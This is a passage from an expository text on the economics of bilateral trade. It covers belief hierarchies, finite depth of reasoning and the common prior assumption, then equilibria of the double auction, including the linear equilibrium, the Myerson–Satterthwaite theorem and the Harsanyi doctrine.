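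The traders in the model must also know the economist's table. In case 2, M can work out what Q will bid only because she knows which belief belongs to Q, which to N, and so on. The analysis treats the table as common knowledge. This adds no further assumption in the universal type space, where a type is a hierarchy and anyone who understands its label knows the beliefs. In a small type space, it means that each trader is certain that the omitted hierarchies are impossible, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel also discuss in what sense one can assume that a model's structure is common knowledge.

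Mertens and Zamir proved that a finite type space can approximate any part of the universal space as closely as one likes, which partly justifies using small models. But closeness here is measured by beliefs, with little weight given to high orders. Two sellers whose hierarchies first differ at order 1,000 therefore count as very close, even if their best asking prices differ.

A type can also contain more than a hierarchy of beliefs. Manea gives an example with two equally likely states. Player 2 moves left or right and earns nothing either way. Player 1 can take a sure payoff of 0.6 or a gamble that pays 1 if player 2's move matches the state and 0 otherwise. If each player has only one type, player 2's move cannot vary with the state. The gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, so player 1 should take the sure 0.6.

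In Manea's other type space, each player has two types. All four types consider the states equally likely, and this is common knowledge, so their hierarchies are the same as before. But certain pairs of types are more likely in one state than in the other. If player 2's two types move differently, one type of player 1 has a two-thirds chance of winning the gamble and should accept it. An equilibrium can therefore depend on information that the hierarchies do not contain. The set of rationalizable actions depends only on the hierarchies if its definition allows a player to think that the state and the opponent's move are correlated.

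A type space need not have a common prior, which is a single distribution from which every type's beliefs follow by conditioning. Manea introduces it as an extra condition, and case 1 violates it. K is certain of facing P, so any common prior that gave K a positive probability would have to give one to the pair K and P as well. P would then have to think K was possible, but P is certain of facing L.

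### Hierarchies that stop

Even in a small type space, a trader has beliefs at every order. Seller M's table has only four rows, but she has a definite belief at order 1,000. In *Finite Depth of Reasoning and Equilibrium Play in Games with Incomplete Information*, Kets (2014) points out that everyone in a Harsanyi type space has an infinite depth of reasoning, meaning beliefs about every possible event at every order. She finds it more plausible that real players stop somewhere, and she changes the definition to allow this.

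The method limits the events to which a type can assign a probability. A seller with a depth of 2 can distinguish buyers by their values and their beliefs about her cost. If buyers differ only in their further beliefs, she can assign a probability to them as a group but not to each one individually.

A depth of 2 is enough in case 1, where the seller's reasoning ends at the second order. The buyers in cases 2 and 3 make different bids, but the seller's beliefs about them first differ at the third order. A seller with a depth of 2 cannot tell these buyers apart, so she cannot assign a probability to a bid of 80 and has no expected payoff to maximise. Kets excludes such situations from equilibrium by requiring that offers not depend on distinctions the other trader cannot draw.

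Finite depth changes the predictions. Kets proved that for any type space with finite depth, some Harsanyi type space reproduces all of its equilibria in every game. But any Harsanyi type space has, in some game, an additional equilibrium that the finite-depth players could not follow.

Stopping at a finite depth does not rule out common belief altogether. Kets (2012), in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty*, gives the example of two people making eye contact across a table. Each believes that they are making eye contact, believes that the other believes it, and so on. They do not have to work through these orders one by one, because all of them hold whenever the two make eye contact. Kets quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that such a chain does not represent "steps in anyone's actual reasoning".

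The two people may also both believe that a burglary has taken place, and each may believe that the other believes it. But this does not settle whether each believes that the other believes that they believe it. With a depth of 2, they can have no belief about that question. Kets shows that, in general, a player can reason about an event beyond their depth only if that event is equivalent to one within their depth. Traders with a shallow depth could therefore have common belief in the rules of the double auction after hearing them announced together. They would find it harder to reason about whether the buyer thinks his lie worked, because no simpler fact settles that.

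In *All Types Naive and Canny*, Heifetz and Kets (2012) constructed a universal type space that contains types with both finite and infinite depths of reasoning. Mertens and Zamir's universal space is the part of it in which everyone has infinite depth and this is common belief. In Heifetz and Kets's space, players with finite depth can reason only about players with a lower depth, and they cannot have common belief in anything substantial. These restrictions make the space less general than Kets's framework but closer to the models that experimenters use.

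The main example is a game in which two people decide whether to invest, and each receives a slightly inaccurate signal about the cost. If infinite depth is common belief, almost every signal leaves only one rationalizable action. But suppose both players have infinite depth and are certain of this up to any chosen order of belief, while a suspicion of finite depth appears at a higher order. If the signals are accurate enough, both actions can then be rationalizable at every cost where the best choice depends on what the other player does.

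### Stopping is not the same as being unsure

Having no third-order belief is different from having a vague one. Suppose a seller with a cost of 20 knows she is in case 2 or case 3 but not which. If she thinks there is a 55 percent chance of case 3, she also thinks there is a 55 percent chance of a bid of 80. Asking 80 earns 33 on average and asking 40 earns 31, so she should ask 80. Her uncertainty is an ordinary probability, so a Harsanyi type can represent it.

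She might instead be willing to say only that the chance of case 3 is between 40 and 60 percent. Ahn's *Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs* (2007) allows a set of probability distributions at every order instead of a single one, and it establishes a universal space for such beliefs. The seller's expected payoff is then a range, from 24 to 36 if she asks 80 and from 28 to 32 if she asks 40. She needs a further rule to choose between the two prices. One such rule is to choose the price with the better worst case, which is 40.

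In both situations, the seller understands the difference between the two buyers and has beliefs about it, however imprecise. A seller with a depth of 2 does not distinguish between them. The two ideas are closest in the extreme case where any probability from 0 to 1 seems possible, which, as Kets notes, could be interpreted as having no belief about the event.

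## How does a common prior simplify the traders' problem?

Most models of bilateral trade avoid the full hierarchy of beliefs by deriving both traders' beliefs from a common prior, a single probability distribution over all pairs of types. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why the vast majority of the literature on differences in information assumes one, openly or tacitly.

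### One distribution behind every belief

Let π(s, t) be the probability that the prior gives to the pair consisting of seller type s and buyer type t. A seller who learns that she is type s then believes that she faces t with probability

π(s, t) / π(s),

where π(s) is the sum of π(s, t) over all buyer types t. The buyer's beliefs follow in the same way, with π(t) below the line. The distribution π is a common prior if these fractions reproduce the beliefs of every type of both traders.

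Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, also requires every type to have positive prior probability. Otherwise, a prior that gave a type zero probability would be trivially consistent with that type's beliefs.

As Lipman points out, the traders' actual belief hierarchies determine whether a common prior exists. Nobody needs to have drawn both types from π and then told each trader only his or her own, even though the definition suggests this.

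### When cost and value are independent

The standard model has one seller type for each cost and one buyer type for each value, and it makes C and V independent. If G(C) is the prior probability of a cost and F(V) that of a value, then

π(C, V) = G(C) × F(V).

Dividing by G(C) leaves F(V), whatever the seller's cost is. Every seller type therefore holds the same belief F about the buyer's value, and every buyer type holds the same belief G about the seller's cost. Both traders know the model, so F and G are common knowledge.

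A seller's hierarchy still has infinitely many orders, but two distributions, F and G, now determine all of them. Her first-order belief is F. At the second order, she is sure that the buyer believes G, and at the third, she is sure that he is sure that she believes F. Later orders continue in the same way.

Crawford uses this model, with C and V spread continuously over the same range, and it is still the usual starting point. In the basic trading problem of *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), each trader knows their own value but only the distribution of the other's. Finding the equilibrium offers takes some calculus when costs and values are continuous, but solving the two-price game requires only two probabilities.

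### The two-price game with two probabilities

Let h be the prior probability that C is 60, and l the prior probability that V is 60. A seller with a cost of 60 still asks 80 and a buyer with a value of 60 still bids 40, because those offers are dominant. The low-cost seller and the high-value buyer each match whichever offer they think the other trader is more likely to make.

Suppose the low-cost seller asks 80 with probability σ and the high-value buyer bids 80 with probability β. Then

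probability of an ask of 80 = h + (1 − h)σ,

probability of a bid of 80 = (1 − l)β.

The probability of an ask of 80 is at least h, and the probability of a bid of 80 is at most 1 − l. These two bounds settle three of the four cases.

| h | l | Low-cost seller asks | High-value buyer bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 80 | 80 |
| Below 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 40 | 40 |
| Above 1/2 | Above 1/2 | 40 | 80 |
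| Below 1/2 | Below 1/2 | 40 or 80 | Same as the low-cost seller |

If h = 0.6 and l = 0.3, the high-value buyer thinks an ask of 80 has a probability of at least 60 percent, so he bids 80 whatever the low-cost seller does. She can work this out, so she expects a bid of 80 with probability 70 percent. Asking 80 earns her 42 on average, compared with 34 for asking 40.

When l is above one half, the low-cost seller needs only her first-order belief. A bid of 40 is more likely than not, so she asks 40. If h is below one half, the high-value buyer expects an ask of 40 and bids 40. If h is above one half, he bids 80, and every pair that can gain from trade does trade.

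With h = 0.4 and l = 0.3, each trader's best offer depends on what the other will offer. If the high-value buyer bids 80, the low-cost seller should ask 80, and if she asks 80, he should bid 80. The same is true of 40. Both pairs of offers are equilibria, and the low-cost seller earns 42 when both offer 80 and 20 when both offer 40. In another equilibrium, she asks 80 with probability 1/6 and he bids 80 with probability 5/7, so that overall, offers of 40 and 80 are equally likely from each side.

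The common prior fixes the traders' beliefs about C and V, but not about offers. Equilibrium also requires their beliefs about offers to be correct. Crawford describes the equilibrium assumption as combining rationality with beliefs that are alike across traders and statistically correct. Even with this assumption, the low-cost seller cannot infer which of the equilibria she is in.

The seller knows that her cost, C, is 20, so h matters to her only because it is what the buyer believes about C. Her belief about h is therefore a second-order belief. When h rises from 0.4 to 0.6, her cost and her belief about his value stay the same, but 80 becomes her only equilibrium ask. Her problem still involves higher-order beliefs, but the regress stops because the economist has fixed them at every order by assumption.

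### When the seller's cost tells her something about the buyer

The seller's cost and the buyer's value may both tend to be high when business is good. The seller can then learn something about the buyer's value from her own cost, as in the following common prior.

| | V = 60 | V = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 20 | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| C = 60 | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

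Here h is 0.55 and l is 0.4. If C and V were independent, the low-cost seller would ask 80. But she knows her cost is 20, and the buyer's value is 60 in 30 of every 45 such cases, so she thinks the probability of a bid of 80 is at most one third.

The high-value buyer believes there is a 75 percent chance (45/60) that the seller's cost is 60, so he bids 80. The low-cost seller earns an average of 26.7 by asking 40 and 20 by asking 80, so she should ask 40.

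Two distributions are no longer enough to describe everybody's beliefs. A high-cost seller thinks there is an 18 percent chance that V is 60, and a low-cost seller thinks there is a 67 percent chance. The buyer does not know which type of seller he faces, so he is also unsure of the seller's first-order belief. But the four probabilities in the table still determine beliefs of every order, because each belief comes from dividing one of these probabilities by its row or column total.

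Kadan (2004), in *Equilibrium in the Two Player, k-Double Auction with Affiliated Private Values*, studies this general kind of positive correlation. When one trader's offer alone sets the price, correlation can make traders' offers more or less aggressive, depending on their own values and the strength of the correlation.

### Three assumptions in one model

The independent model makes three assumptions that are easy to mistake for one: beliefs come from a single prior, do not vary with type, and are common knowledge.

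In the double auction, the single prior adds almost nothing to the other two assumptions. Suppose every seller has the same belief F about the buyer's value V, every buyer has the same belief G about the seller's cost C, and this is common knowledge. F and G cannot contradict each other because they are about different variables. As long as they give every possible value and cost a positive probability, their product F × G is a common prior, however inaccurate they are. For example, sellers might think that 30 percent of buyers have a value of 60 when the true figure is 80 percent, and buyers might be just as wrong about costs.

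When both traders are uncertain about the same thing, their beliefs can be inconsistent with any common prior. In Lipman's example, an asset is worth either 1 or 2. Its owner thinks the probability that it is worth 1 is two thirds, and the other player thinks it is one third. These beliefs do not vary with type and are common knowledge, but no common prior can produce them. The owner expects the asset to be worth 4/3 and the other player expects 5/3, so both know that both would trade at 3/2. This gain comes entirely from disagreement, and risk-neutral players with a common prior could not have common knowledge of it. In the double auction, the gain comes from the difference between C and V.

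A common prior restricts the double auction once beliefs vary with type. With two costs and two values, there are four beliefs, one for each type. But the joint table has only three free probabilities, because its four entries must add up to 1. The four beliefs therefore have to satisfy one condition. Writing the odds of an event as its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, the condition is

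(low-cost seller's odds on V = 100) ÷ (high-cost seller's odds on V = 100) = (low-value buyer's odds on C = 60) ÷ (high-value buyer's odds on C = 60).

Both sides equal 1/9 in the correlated example. If all buyers hold the same belief, the right-hand side is 1, so all sellers must also hold the same belief.

Now suppose low-cost sellers think there is a 40 percent chance that V is 100, high-cost sellers think there is an 80 percent chance, and every buyer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that C is 60. No common prior fits these beliefs, although they can be common knowledge and nobody is certain of anything false. An economist could still look for an equilibrium, because each trader's best offer depends only on their own belief and the other trader's offer rule.

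Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gives a general test that does not require finding the prior. It takes one trader's expectation of some quantity, then the other trader's expectation of that expectation, and so on, alternating between them. In the example just given, let the quantity be the probability that C is 60 and V is 100:

- Starting with the seller, a low-cost seller answers 0 and a high-cost seller answers 80 percent. Every buyer thinks the two sellers are equally likely, so he expects an answer of 40 percent, and all further expectations are 40 percent.
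- Starting with the buyer, a low-value buyer answers 0 and a high-value buyer answers 50 percent. A low-cost seller expects 20 percent and a high-cost seller expects 40 percent. Every buyer expects the average of these, 30 percent, and all further expectations are 30 percent.

The two chains end at different numbers, so there is no common prior. Samet proved that in finite type spaces where traders never rule out the truth, a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all such chains converge to the same number. If the traders have no common knowledge that narrows down the possible pairs of types, they can have at most one common prior.

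### Certainties that a common prior excludes

Case 1 has no common prior because the low-cost seller K is certain of facing buyer P, while P is sure that C is 60 and therefore rules out K. Lipman gives a similar example, in which nobody with a common prior can be sure both that a parameter is low and that another player thinks a low value is impossible.

His condition that every type has a positive probability rules out a prior that puts all its weight on the high-cost seller L and the buyer P. This prior reproduces the beliefs of both and fails only because it gives K, the actual seller, zero probability.

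Two pairs of beliefs in Case 2 conflict with a common prior. Seller M is certain she faces buyer Q, but Q is certain he does not face her. Q is instead certain he faces the deceived seller N, who is certain she does not face him.

Traders who share a common prior can still be certain of something false. Suppose the prior gives a probability of one half to each of two pairs: a low-cost seller with a buyer who is sure that C is 20, and a high-cost seller with a buyer who is sure that C is 60. If the low-cost seller in fact meets the second buyer, he is wrongly certain that C is 60, and she is wrongly certain that she is facing the first buyer. Lipman uses a separate assumption, called nondelusion, to require that the actual situation have a positive prior probability. Even without that assumption, a common prior excludes a seller who thinks the buyer may be certain of something she knows to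 be false.

Replacing certainty with a high probability removes the conflict. If the buyer in case 1 is only 99 percent sure that C is 60, a common prior with h = 0.99 and l = 0 fits, and the seller should still ask 80. Case 2 can be represented by 19 equally likely draws, divided among three pairs of types.

| Pair | Seller's cost | Buyer's value | Draws out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller M, buyer Q | 20 | 100 | 4 |
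| Seller N, buyer Q | 20 | 100 | 6 |
| Seller N, buyer R | 20 | 60 | 9 |

Buyer Q appears in ten draws and faces the deceived seller N in six of them, so he is 60 percent sure that his lie worked. Seller N appears in fifteen draws and faces the low-value buyer R in nine, so she is 60 percent sure that V is 60. R bids 40, so N asks 40, Q bids 40 and M asks 40, as in the original case.

The common prior limits how often M can occur. For Q and N each to be 99 percent sure instead of 60 percent, the three pairs must occur in the proportions 1 : 99 : 9,801, so M is the seller in about one draw out of 9,900. Under a common prior, a buyer can be almost sure of something false, but only if that belief would usually be correct.

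Lipman proved a more general result. In finite models, a common prior places only one restriction on beliefs up to any finite order. It must be common knowledge that the players give zero probability to the same events. Any finite model that meets this condition has a counterpart with a common prior and the same beliefs up to any chosen finite order.

To match ten orders of belief in the example of the asset worth 1 or 2, Lipman's proof uses 1,024 copies of each state, all equally likely. The owner's information groups two copies of the low state with one of the high state, so she believes with probability two thirds that the asset is worth 1. The other player's information groups one low copy with two high copies. The owner's groups use up the low copies first, and the remaining high copies form a group in which she knows that the asset is worth 2. But reaching that group from the first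 copy takes more than ten steps of reasoning about the other's information.

So a seller's first thousand orders of belief could not show that she and the buyer lack a common prior, unless one of them ruled out something the other thought possible. *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors in Infinite Models* also finds a restriction on the tails of beliefs when a model has a countable infinity of states.

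### When the distribution is not common knowledge

The low-cost seller in the two-price game does not need to know h and l exactly. She should ask 80 if she thinks V is more likely to be 100 than 60 and is sure that every high-value buyer thinks C is more likely to be 60 than 20. This holds even if the traders disagree about everything else.

Liang (2020), in *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians*, develops a general model in which players are sure only that each other's beliefs lie within a certain set. They see the same data and have common knowledge of a set of reasonable ways to interpret it, but each may use a different one. Liang applies the model to a sale in which neither side knows what the good is worth, which is a different problem from the double auction. Under a common prior, a seller who must pay to enter the market stays out. But if the players have seen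 only 20 past goods with ten attributes each, there is a 99 percent chance that the data permit beliefs under which entering is rationalizable. That chance shrinks to zero as the number of past goods grows.

Seemüller (2013), in *On Information Asymmetry as a Source of Value*, relaxes the assumption in the double auction. The seller's cost and the buyer's value are spread uniformly around an average that neither trader knows. If the average is 100 and the spread is 30 percent, both lie between 70 and 130, but a seller with a cost of 90 cannot tell whether that is high or low. So she cannot work out the highest likely bid, which she needs for the best-ask formula with uniform bids. Seemüller argues that without a benchmark, a trader can only set a bid or ask by multiplying their own value or cost by a fixed factor.

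If both traders offer their own numbers, they trade half the time, and with a spread of 30 percent each gains an average of 5. If the buyer instead chooses the best factor against an honest seller, they trade only about 32 percent of the time. The traders still have common knowledge of the percentage spread, so the model still assumes a shared distribution, but a less demanding one.

*Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model* (Nehama, 2016) removes the probabilities. Each trader knows only which costs or values the other might have. A trader chooses the offer with the best worst-case payoff and breaks ties by comparing the best cases. Under this rule, every equilibrium of the double auction uses at most two prices. For example, if costs can be anything from 10 to 30 and values anything from 20 to 40, one equilibrium has prices of 15 and 35. Sellers ask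 35 if their cost is above 15 and 15 otherwise, and buyers bid 35 if their value is above 35 and 15 otherwise.

In the two-price game, Nehama's rule gives a single answer. A low-cost seller asks 40, which earns her at least 20, because asking 80 could earn her nothing if she meets a low-value buyer, who bids 40. A high-value buyer bids 80, which guarantees him a gain of at least 20 even if he meets a high-cost seller. Neither trader uses h or l, and every trade that would benefit both sides takes place.

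This simplicity reduces the seller's earnings when she has some idea of the probabilities. If only 1 percent of buyers have a value of 60, she earns 39.8 on average by asking 40 but would earn 59.4 by asking 80.

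## What do traders offer in equilibrium?

To find an equilibrium, we only need two rules that are best replies to each other, one that turns costs into asks and one that turns values into bids. We do not have to follow the chain of beliefs from one order to the next. Let C and V be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, as in the standard example, and let this be common knowledge.

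### The linear equilibrium

A seller who expects bids spread uniformly up to B should ask (2C + B)/3, and a buyer who expects asks spread uniformly upward from A should bid (2V + A)/3. Suppose both traders follow these formulas. Each bid is then A/3 plus two thirds of the buyer's value V. Since V is uniformly distributed, the bids are too, and the same reasoning applies to the asks. Both traders are therefore right to expect uniformly distributed offers, and it remains only to find A and B.

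The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, and the lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0:

B = (2 + A)/3 and A = B/3.

Putting the second equation into the first gives B = 2/3 + B/9, so B = 3/4 and A = 1/4. The two rules are

ask = 2C/3 + 1/4 and bid = 2V/3 + 1/12.

Chatterjee and Samuelson found this equilibrium. In it, a seller with a cost of 0.25 asks 0.417, the same price she asked when she guessed that bids would run up to 0.75, and that guess is now correct.

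As before, a trader who cannot make a profitable deal may make any offer that prevents a trade. Here, these traders are sellers with a cost above 3/4 and buyers with a value below 1/4.

The bid is at least the ask when 2V/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2C/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to

V ≥ C + 1/4.

If C is 0.2 and V is 0.6, the seller asks 0.383, the buyer bids 0.483, and they trade at 0.433. If C is 0.4 and V is still 0.6, the seller asks 0.517. This is more than the buyer bids, so they do not trade, although the object is worth 0.2 more to the buyer than to the seller.

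V exceeds C half of the time, but the traders make a deal with probability only 9/32, or about 28 percent, so they miss 44 percent of the beneficial trades. These are the trades with the least to gain, so the share of gains lost is smaller. The expected gains are 9/64 (about 0.141), which is 84 percent of the 1/6 (about 0.167) the traders would gain if every beneficial trade took place.

### Why no trading rule rescues every trade

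The double auction might simply be a bad rule. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that changing the rule cannot fully solve the problem. Their theorem is about one seller and one buyer who are risk-neutral and whose cost and value are independent. The cost can fall anywhere in some interval, with a positive probability density throughout, and so can the value. If the two intervals overlap, no trading rule has an equilibrium that meets all of these conditions:

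- The traders exchange the object whenever V is above C, and never when V is below C.
- No trader who knows his or her own cost or value expects to lose by taking part.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.

The condition on taking part is essential. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found rules that achieve every beneficial trade in equilibrium without a subsidy, but some traders could expect to do worse under those rules than by not taking part.

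The proof begins with a simplification called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any trading rule, a mediator could privately ask both traders for their numbers, work out the offers they would have made in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a seller could gain by lying to the mediator, she could also have gained in the original game by making the offer of a seller with a different cost, which is impossible in an equilibrium. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the mediated rule, so the proof only needs to consider mediated rules in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

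Suppose one seller's cost is C and another's is lower by a very small amount Δ. A seller who reports C makes a sale with probability P(C). If the low-cost seller reported C, she would sell as often as the other seller and at the same prices, but would earn Δ more on each sale. For her to report honestly, the rule must give her an expected profit at least Δ × P(C) higher than the other seller's.

Repeating this comparison from the highest cost downward gives the least that each seller must earn. When the rule achieves every beneficial trade, a seller with a cost of t sells whenever V is above t, so P(t) = 1 − t. Adding up these probabilities for all costs between C and 1 gives

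(1 − C)²/2.

This is also the entire expected gain from trade for a seller with a cost of C. A seller with a cost of 0.25, for example, must earn 0.281, which leaves nothing for the buyers she trades with. By the same argument, each buyer must also earn the entire gain he can expect to create. On average, the seller and buyer each need 1/6, but trade creates a total gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute at least another 1/6.

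Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the theorem fails without positive densities. In their example, C is either 1 or 4 and V is either 0 or 3, each with probability one half. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree achieves every beneficial trade. The two-price game also achieves every beneficial trade when costs of 60 and values of 60 are both more likely than not. But if costs and values can also fall anywhere in between, with even a small positive density, the theorem applies again.

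Whether efficient trade is possible also depends on how traders value money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) assumes that the object is a normal good, which people want more as they become richer, instead of assuming that a trader's payoff is just money plus the worth of the object. Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information.

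### The most that any rule can achieve

Since some beneficial trades must fail, Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for the rule with the largest expected gains. Let F(V) now be the probability that the buyer's value is at most V, and let f(V) be its density. G(C) and g(C) are the same for the seller's cost. The condition that a rule must satisfy is that

V − C − (1 − F(V))/f(V) − G(C)/g(C),

averaged over the pairs that trade, is not negative. The two fractions are the price of honesty. If the rule lets a seller with a cost of C trade more often, it must also pay more to every seller with a lower cost, since they could all imitate her. The fraction G(C) measures how many such sellers there are. The other fraction does the same for buyers with higher values.

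For uniform distributions, the expression becomes 2(V − C) − 1, so the average difference between value and cost must be at least 1/2 among the pairs that trade. If every beneficial trade took place, the average would be only 1/3. Excluding the trades with the smallest gains raises the average with the least loss of total gains. If the rule excludes every pair whose difference is below d, the average for the remaining pairs is d + (1 − d)/3, which reaches 1/2 at d = 1/4.

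Those are exactly the trades that take place in the linear equilibrium. Therefore, no equilibrium of any trading rule can have expected gains above 9/64, as long as traders are free to stay out and receive no subsidy. Economists call such an outcome second best because it is the best a rule can achieve given the traders' incentives.

The double auction's success here depends on the uniform distribution. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that its equilibria are inefficient for all but exceptional distributions of costs and values. When they are inefficient, some other rule would do better, though it too would miss some beneficial trades. Crawford therefore calls the result for the uniform case a coincidence.

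The second best can also secure less than 84 percent of the full gains from trade. Liu, Qin, Ren and colleagues (2026) put the share at one half in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*.

### An equilibrium at every price

The same game with the same common prior has many equilibria besides the linear one, so finding the linear equilibrium does not fully solve the seller's problem. MIT OpenCourseWare describes a simple kind, with one equilibrium for each price x between 0 and 1. Sellers with a cost of at most x ask x, and all other sellers ask 1. Buyers with a value of at least x bid x, and all other buyers bid 0.

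A seller who asks for more than x loses the sale, and one who asks for less only lowers the price she receives, just as when the cost and value are publicly known. A seller with a cost above x could sell only at a loss. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

The two trade when C is at most x and V is at least x, which has a probability of x(1 − x). When they do, the average difference between V and C is 1/2, so the expected gains are

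x(1 − x)/2.

The expected gain from trade at a single price x is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/8, and it falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. Even the best single price yields less than the linear equilibrium because it allows some trades with small gains and prevents some with large ones. At a price of 0.5, a seller with a cost of 0.49 trades with a buyer whose value is 0.51, and their joint gain is 0.02. A seller with a cost of 0.55 does not trade with a buyer whose value is 0.95, so they forgo a joint gain of 0.40.

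Equilibria with more than one price also exist. Suppose sellers ask 0.4 if their cost is at most 0.3, ask 0.6 if it is between 0.3 and 0.6, and otherwise ask 1. Buyers bid 0.6 if their value is at least 0.7, bid 0.4 if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and otherwise bid 0. A seller with a cost of exactly 0.3 then meets each of the two serious bids with a probability of 30 percent. An ask of 0.4 earns her

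0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09,

and an ask of 0.6 earns her 0.3 × 0.3, which is also 0.09. Sellers with lower costs care more about making a sale and prefer to ask 0.4, and those with higher costs prefer 0.6. The buyers' rule works in the same way, so the two rules are an equilibrium.

The table compares these equilibria. The last two columns give the expected payoffs of one particular seller and one particular buyer.

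| Equilibrium | Chance of a trade | Expected gains | Seller with C = 0.25 | Buyer with V = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price, 0.1 | 9% | 0.045 | 0 | 0.065 |
| One price, 0.25 | 19% | 0.094 | 0 | 0.125 |
| One price, 0.5 | 25% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| One price, 0.75 | 19% | 0.094 | 0.125 | 0 |
| One price, 0.9 | 9% | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Two offers, 0.4 and 0.6 | 27% | 0.135 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
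| Linear | 28% | 0.141 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In all of these, offers either jump between a few prices or follow a straight line. They can also follow curves. Let c(p) be the cost of the seller who asks p, and let v(p) be the value of the buyer who bids p. Balancing a higher price against lost sales, as in the best-ask formula, and doing the same for the buyer, gives

(1 − v)/2 = (p − c) × v′ and c/2 = (v − p) × c′,

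where v′ and c′ are the rates at which v and c rise with p. The linear rules satisfy both equations, with v′ and c′ equal to 3/2. But the equations determine only how v and c change from one price to the next, not where they start. Someone could begin with a different seller and a different buyer who both offer 0.5, for instance, and work outward from there to a different pair of rules. Satterthwaite and Williams proved that the double auction has multiple equilibria for a whole class of beliefs, so this freedom is not peculiar to the uniform case.

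In *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989) describe two families of equilibria for uniform distributions. The offer rules are smooth in one family and step functions in the other, which stay level and then jump, like the rules with one or two prices. Both families are uncountably infinite, and the efficiency of their equilibria ranges from the second best down to zero. Leininger, Linhart and Radner found a similar situation when costs and values are independent but not uniform.

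### What the seller still has to guess

For the seller with a cost of 0.25, the equilibria with one price alone can justify any ask from just above 0.25 to just below 1. In each of them, she is rational, knows the distribution of V, and has a correct belief about the buyer's offers. The common prior fixes her beliefs about costs and values at every order, but it barely narrows the range of asks she could justify.

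She therefore also needs a belief about which equilibrium the buyer is playing. If she is wrong, she can lose the sale. Suppose she asks 0.417, as in the linear equilibrium, but buyers follow the one-price equilibrium at 0.4. No bid reaches her ask, so she earns nothing, while an ask of 0.4 would have earned her 0.09 on average. If buyers instead follow the one-price equilibrium at 0.6, she sells to 40 percent of them at a price of 0.508 and earns 0.103 on average. An ask of 0.6 would have sold to the same buyers at 0.6 and earned her 0.14.

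The seller also can't work out which equilibrium to play by thinking harder about the buyer's position. He faces the same choice, so the regress returns, this time about the offers themselves. No fact about C or V will end it, just as in the two-price game when low costs and high values were both more likely than not.

### Reasons to expect the linear equilibrium

Economists usually concentrate on the linear equilibrium, partly because it is efficient. No pair of rules that the traders could agree on before learning their own numbers would give larger total expected gains, and this pair divides the gains equally, with 9/128 for each trader. Every seller and every buyer also does at least as well in the linear equilibrium as in the one-price equilibrium at 0.5.

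The argument weakens once each trader knows their own cost or value. A seller with a cost of 0.25 earns 0.125 in the linear equilibrium, but she would earn 0.141 if everyone used a price of 0.625. At that price, a buyer with a value of 0.75 would earn only 0.078 instead of 0.125. The two would therefore prefer different equilibria, and the rules of the double auction give them no chance to discuss which one to play. For most other distributions of costs and values, no equilibrium of the double auction is second best, so that criterion cannot select one.

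In the linear equilibrium, a small error in the ask also costs the seller little. In a one-price equilibrium, asking even slightly too much loses every sale, so traders who are slightly unsure of each other's offers would find it hard to stay at a single price unless something made that price obvious to both. This is a reason to doubt the step-function equilibria, but it doesn't single out the linear one, because small errors can cost little in other equilibria with smooth rules too.

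Simplicity is not a strong reason to expect traders to use straight-line strategies. A straight line is easy to describe, but "ask 0.5 if that covers your cost" is easier still, and two strangers might both think of 0.5 because it is halfway between 0 and 1. MIT OpenCourseWare explains that computing all the equilibria of such games is difficult, so economists often look only for those of a particular form. Straight lines appeal partly because they make the calculation possible, but traders need not think of them for that reason. With other distributions of values and costs, straight-line strategies are generally no longer best replies to each other, and the traders would have to find a curve instead.

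Leininger, Linhart and Radner thought the number of equilibria was discouraging for anyone who wanted to use the double auction in practice, but that it might still be workable if bargainers kept to the linear equilibrium. The bids of laboratory subjects in Radner and Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* broadly fitted that equilibrium.

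## Is there good reason to assume a common prior?

Every equilibrium described above assumes a common prior that both traders know. When cost and value are independent, assuming a single prior adds little, and the stronger assumption is that each trader knows what the other believes. But the two assumptions are connected, because if people with the same information can reasonably hold only one set of beliefs, a seller who knows what the buyer has seen can work out what the buyer believes.

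### The Harsanyi doctrine

Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, calls this view the Harsanyi doctrine. As an argument for a common prior, it has three premises:

1. Rational people with the same information hold the same probabilities.
2. If we take away everything that only one of the traders has learned, the information that remains is the same for both.
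3. When traders learn something, they condition on it.

Under a common prior, both traders would hold the same distribution if neither had private information, and their present beliefs come from conditioning this distribution on what each has learned.

The doctrine allows a lot of disagreement. In the earlier example with correlated costs and values, high-cost and low-cost sellers hold very different beliefs about V, but only because their own costs differ.

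Economists let people differ in their tastes, so one could ask why people should not also differ in their probabilities. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, replies that tastes are personal in a way that probabilities are not. It makes sense to ask an expert how likely something is, but not what one ought to like. We also criticise people for wishful thinking, which would be odd if every probability were as good as any other. On this view, the buyer can be mistaken about the chance that C is 60, though not about what the object is worth to him.

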